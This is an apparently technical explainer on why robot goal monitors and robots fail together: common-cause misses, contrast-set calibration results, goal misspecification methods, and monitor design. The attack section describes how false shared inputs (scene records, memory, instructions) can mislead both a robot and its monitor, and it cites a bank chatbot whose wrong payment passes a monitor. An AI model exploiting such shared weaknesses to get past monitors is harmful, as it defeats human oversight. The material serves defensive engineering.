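A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover two-legged, four-legged and other industrial mobile robots that need power to stay upright. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and that publication was planned for about May 2028. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, and that the adaptation of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

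## When do the monitor and the robot fail together?

Adding a second goal monitor helps only if it catches some deviations the first one misses. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of deviations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same deviation in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases. If half of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as glare on a shared camera, that figure rises to about 5%.

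Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. A simple model splits each monitor's miss rate *p* into a shared fraction β and an independent remainder:

$$P(\text{both miss})\approx\beta p+\big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

If each monitor misses 10% of cases (*p* = 10%) and half of those misses are shared (β = 0.5), two monitors both miss 5.25% of cases. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would lower this only to 5.01%, whereas three independent monitors would all miss only 0.1%. Reducing β to 0.1 would help much more than adding the third monitor, because two monitors would then both miss only 1.8%.

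The monitor and the robot can fail together when the same problem misleads both. Suppose half of a robot arm's deliveries to the wrong bin happen because the marking on a bin is hard to read, and the monitor reads that marking through the same camera as the arm. If the monitor misses all of these deliveries and 10% of the other wrong ones, it misses 55% of wrong deliveries overall. An engineer who tested the monitor by deliberately sending the arm to the wrong bin in good light would have measured a miss rate of 10%.

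| What the robot and monitor share | How both could go wrong on the bench |
|---|---|
| Camera | Glare hides the marking that distinguishes the bins |
| Pretrained network (backbone) | The network represents the two bins almost identically |
| Training data | Most demonstrations ended at the right bin, so a delivery there looks normal |
| Specification | The technician forgot to say that only capped vials belong in the left bin |

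### When the scene or the wording changes

A monitor that uses a VLA's internal features shares the VLA's camera, its backbone and often much of its training data. If clutter or an unusual instruction changes those features, the policy may fail just as the monitor's score becomes unreliable. The alarm threshold is also a weakness, because engineers calibrated it on rollouts without the change. The monitor produces false alarms if the change raises the scores of good rollouts, and misses failures if it lowers the scores of bad ones.

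Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare the SAFE failure detector for such changes using contrast sets, which are rollouts under small changes that leave the goal the same. In simulation, they added irrelevant objects to the scene or had ChatGPT reword the instruction, then reran the policy because the robot might move differently. On a physical Franka arm, they also changed backgrounds and rearranged objects. They added these rollouts to the detector's training data, its calibration data or both.

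The tests used stronger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting on the physical arm. The table gives F1 scores for a false alarm target of 10%.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | Contrast sets in training | Contrast sets in calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
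| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

A score of 0.17 means SAFE missed the great majority of π0's failures on the physical arm. Including contrast sets in training helped considerably, but also using them in calibration erased some of the improvement. Successful rollouts in changed scenes probably have higher failure scores, so calibrating on them raises the threshold and causes SAFE to miss more failures.

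Even the improved detectors did poorly with π0 on the physical arm. The best one had an average F1 score of 0.58 across false alarm targets from 10% to 90%. A monitor that raised an alarm in every rollout would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the rollouts failed and F1 does not count successful rollouts in which the monitor correctly stays silent.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also report gains in the area under the ROC curve, but they count only the part of the curve that their thresholds reached. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0 on this measure and 50 on the usual one. Changing only the calibration data raised the score for π0 in simulation from 33 to 44, with the same network producing the failure scores. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from thresholds that cover a wider range of false positive rates, not from better separation of good and bad rollouts.

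The best amount of variety is also unclear. Combining visual changes with rewording gave the highest F1 for both policies in simulation. For OpenVLA, F1 was 0.96 with both, compared with 0.92 for visual changes alone. By the area measure, however, π0's detector did worse with both kinds of change (28) than with visual changes alone (47). Adding more kinds, such as different lighting and table textures, generally made detection worse than using only extra objects and rewording.

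Simulated rollouts can replace some of the expensive physical ones. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on contrast sets from the physical arm had an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on physical rollouts.

All these figures measure recovery under changed conditions, not how much performance dropped when the conditions changed. Contrast sets also don't restore the conformal guarantee, and a change they leave out can still cause detection errors.

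The changes in the main tests did not alter the goal, so they provide little evidence about goal deviations. In a side experiment, Rajaprakash and colleagues told π0 *not* to do the original task and counted a rollout as successful if π0 did not achieve the original goal. Success fell from above 90% to around 50%, which suggests that π0 still did the forbidden task about half the time. Adding such rollouts to the contrast sets did not improve failure detection. For the bench, an engineer would need rollouts in which the change also alters the correct movement, for example by swapping the bins.

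### When the specification is wrong

When the error is in the specification, as with the uncapped vial, the shared fraction β is 1. Ten monitors compiled from the same faulty sentence will all miss it, even if each has its own camera and network.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give a formal definition of this problem. They represent a goal as a set of facts that should hold at the end. Let *G*ᴴ be the goal that the person states and *G*\* the goal that the person really has. The function 𝒯(π, *I*, *D*) gives the state that results from carrying out plan π from the starting state *I*, according to the robot's model *D* of what its actions do. The stated goal is misaligned if there is a plan that achieves it without achieving the real one:

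$$\exists\,\pi:\quad \mathcal{T}(\pi,I,D)\supseteq G^{H}\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{T}(\pi,I,D)\not\supseteq G^{*}$$

Suppose a technician says "put the vial in the left bin" but also wants the cap on. The instruction is misaligned by this definition because a plan that delivers an uncapped vial would satisfy it, even if the robot chooses a different plan. Almost any everyday instruction is misaligned in this sense, because people leave out whatever seems obvious.

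*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) illustrates the definition with a bank's chatbot. A customer asks it to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. A monitor that checks only whether the rent is paid would report success.

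### Using the plan the person expected

Asking "is that all you want?" won't reliably fix the specification. Someone ordering tea, for example, wouldn't think to say that it should contain water. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the robot examine the plan the person expects it to follow.

In one example, someone asks a household robot for tea. The nearest leaves are poor, and the person expects the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it and take the good leaves from a high shelf. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out that the person expects this plan to end with tea made from good leaves and the ladder beside the cupboard. The real goal must be some part of that expected result, so the robot has to find out whether the person cares about the leaves, the ladder or both.

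If the robot can achieve everything in the expected result by some other route, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time. To choose the question, it estimates how likely each fact *f* is to belong to the real goal:

$$p(f\in G^{*})\propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^{H})-C(\hat\pi_f)|}$$

*C*(π^H) is the cost of the person's plan, and *C*(π̂_f) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan that achieves the stated goal plus *f*, both according to the person's beliefs about the robot. Here β is the inefficiency weight used in goal recognition, not the shared fraction of misses. Fetching a ladder wastes effort if any tea will do, but it makes sense if the leaves matter. Likewise, if the technician's expected plan at the bench includes an extra step to fit a cap, the cap is probably part of the goal.

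The robot stops asking questions once it can achieve every confirmed fact and every fact it has not yet asked about, or once it knows that it cannot achieve the real goal. It needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. It saved few questions in block-stacking problems, where it asked an average of 2.6 to 7.3 out of a possible 3 to 8. In one problem about a planetary rover, it asked an average of 29.3 out of 55, which is a lot for a technician to answer.

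These were computer experiments with artificial users. Mechergui and Sreedharan created each faulty specification by deleting one fact from a known goal. They assumed that the user answers truthfully, that the robot knows what the user believes about it, and that the user's plan, as the user imagines it, achieves the real goal. If the technician forgot the cap in the plan as well as in the instruction, the method may never generate a question about it.

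### Letting a language model ask

Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models could do this job. They removed one to five facts from the goal in each planning problem, then gave the model the remaining goal, the user's expected plan and descriptions of what the robot and the user each believed. The models asked questions only when told to, and their questions went to another language model that knew the full goal and played the user.

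The table shows how often two of the models found all the missing facts without adding wrong ones. The "before" columns are for models that had the user's plan but asked no questions.

| Problem type | Gemma-4-26B, before and after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, before and after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 18%, 55% | 27%, 35% |
| Making children's snacks | 24%, 32% | 25%, 22% |
| Driving and deliveries | 32%, 42% | 45%, 45% |
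| Planetary rovers | 29%, 39% | 56%, 52% |
| Satellites | 8%, 9% | 15%, 16% |

Questions helped Gemma in every type of problem, though only slightly in the satellite problems, and made little consistent difference for Qwen. They also led both models to invent requirements more often. The share of answers containing at least one unwanted fact rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An invented requirement would cause false alarms if it were in a goal monitor and unwanted actions if it were in the robot's instruction.

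The simulated user was a poor substitute for a person because it often listed the missing goals outright, which made the task too easy, and sometimes gave false information. Both models are also fairly small, and a frontier model might do better. But neither the expected plan nor the questions reliably repaired the specification in these tests, so a technician should check the revised version before both the robot and the monitor start using it.

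### When someone interferes on purpose

Accidental faults affect the robot and its monitor together only some of the time, but an attacker can look for a fault that affects both. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences and sorted them by the part of the system involved.

The robot and its monitor may share the user's instruction, camera images, stored memories, estimated object positions, and messages from other software or robots. False information in any of these can affect both. If the shared record labels the right-hand bin as the left one, even a correctly written rule such as **G**(*release* → *over_left*) will allow a release over the wrong bin. Liu and colleagues make the same point about language models that judge a robot's plan. If the planner and the judge use the same model, similar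 prompts or the same description of the scene, one weakness may cause both to fail.

Of the 61 defence records, 46 (75%) cover a point late in the chain, where the model's output becomes a command, such as a gripper movement or a call to a robot skill. These defences check commands against limits, correct them, or monitor for failure as the robot moves. Only eight cover the robot's record of the world, and two cover its memory and other background information. These counts reflect where researchers have worked and don't measure how likely each attack is.

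A check on commands works even when earlier defences have failed. It can stop an arm from moving too fast, whatever misled the policy. But it cannot detect that a slow delivery is going to the wrong bin if its information about the bins is false. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend attaching a source and a level of authority to each piece of information. The robot could then use a sign reading "vials here" to understand the scene without letting it override the technician's instructions.

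They also argue that a single detection rate says too little about a defence. A robot that refuses every request resists every attack and is useless. Evaluations should report the fall in successful attacks together with:

- success on ordinary tasks and the rate of false stops
- the delay, the computing cost and how often the defence intervenes
- how often the robot recovers afterwards
- whether the same false input can mislead both the robot and the monitor

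They would also count success separately at each stage, since an attack may change the plan without changing where the vial ends up.

### Making the monitor different from the robot

Separate sensors are the most obvious way to reduce shared misses. A barcode scanner can identify the vial without the robot's camera, and a light barrier across the opening of the right-hand bin can detect the gripper before it releases the vial. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that different sensors may still share a clock, a calibration procedure, a processor or a power supply. The survey also advises against averaging sensors that disagree. If the camera places the gripper over the left-hand bin and the light barrier detects it at the right-hand one, the arm should hold the vial until someone finds out why. The survey bases these recommendations on engineering arguments and doesn't measure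 how many joint misses separate sensors prevent.

Using a different model family for the monitor may also help, but two families can learn the same bias from overlapping data. Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluations record how independent a defence is, but they do not measure how much using a different family helps. Sentinel gives some indirect support for mixing methods. Its vision-language model caught many failures that its check on action chunks missed, but its tests did not involve wrong goals.

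An engineer can measure how much the two monitors' misses overlap by running both on the same deviating rollouts. If each misses 20 out of 200 and the misses are independent, both will miss about two of the same rollouts. If they miss ten of the same rollouts, about half of each monitor's misses probably share a cause. The test should include glare, clutter and reworded instructions, because the misses may overlap only under those conditions.

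Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms if either monitor can stop the arm. If their errors are independent and each has a false positive rate of 10%, together they interrupt 19% of acceptable rollouts. Requiring both to agree lowers this to 1%, but then a deviation gets through whenever either monitor misses it. If each independently misses 10% of deviations, 19% get through.

Simple physical limits make a good last layer of protection because they don't depend on the robot's understanding of the task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends running force and collision protection locally, with no way for the task model to override it. Light arms, compliant joints and mechanical stops can reduce the harm from a mistake even when every camera and network is wrong. Among these measures, certified limits on speed, force and position have the best evidence of reliability,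 but they cover physical hazards and usually can't detect a wrong delivery.

On the bench, a locked lid on the right bin would come close to a physical limit on the goal. It would stay shut even if glare or a misleading instruction sent the robot to that bin. But someone still has to decide which bin to lock, and if the technician has confused the two, the lid will keep the robot out of the bin it should use.
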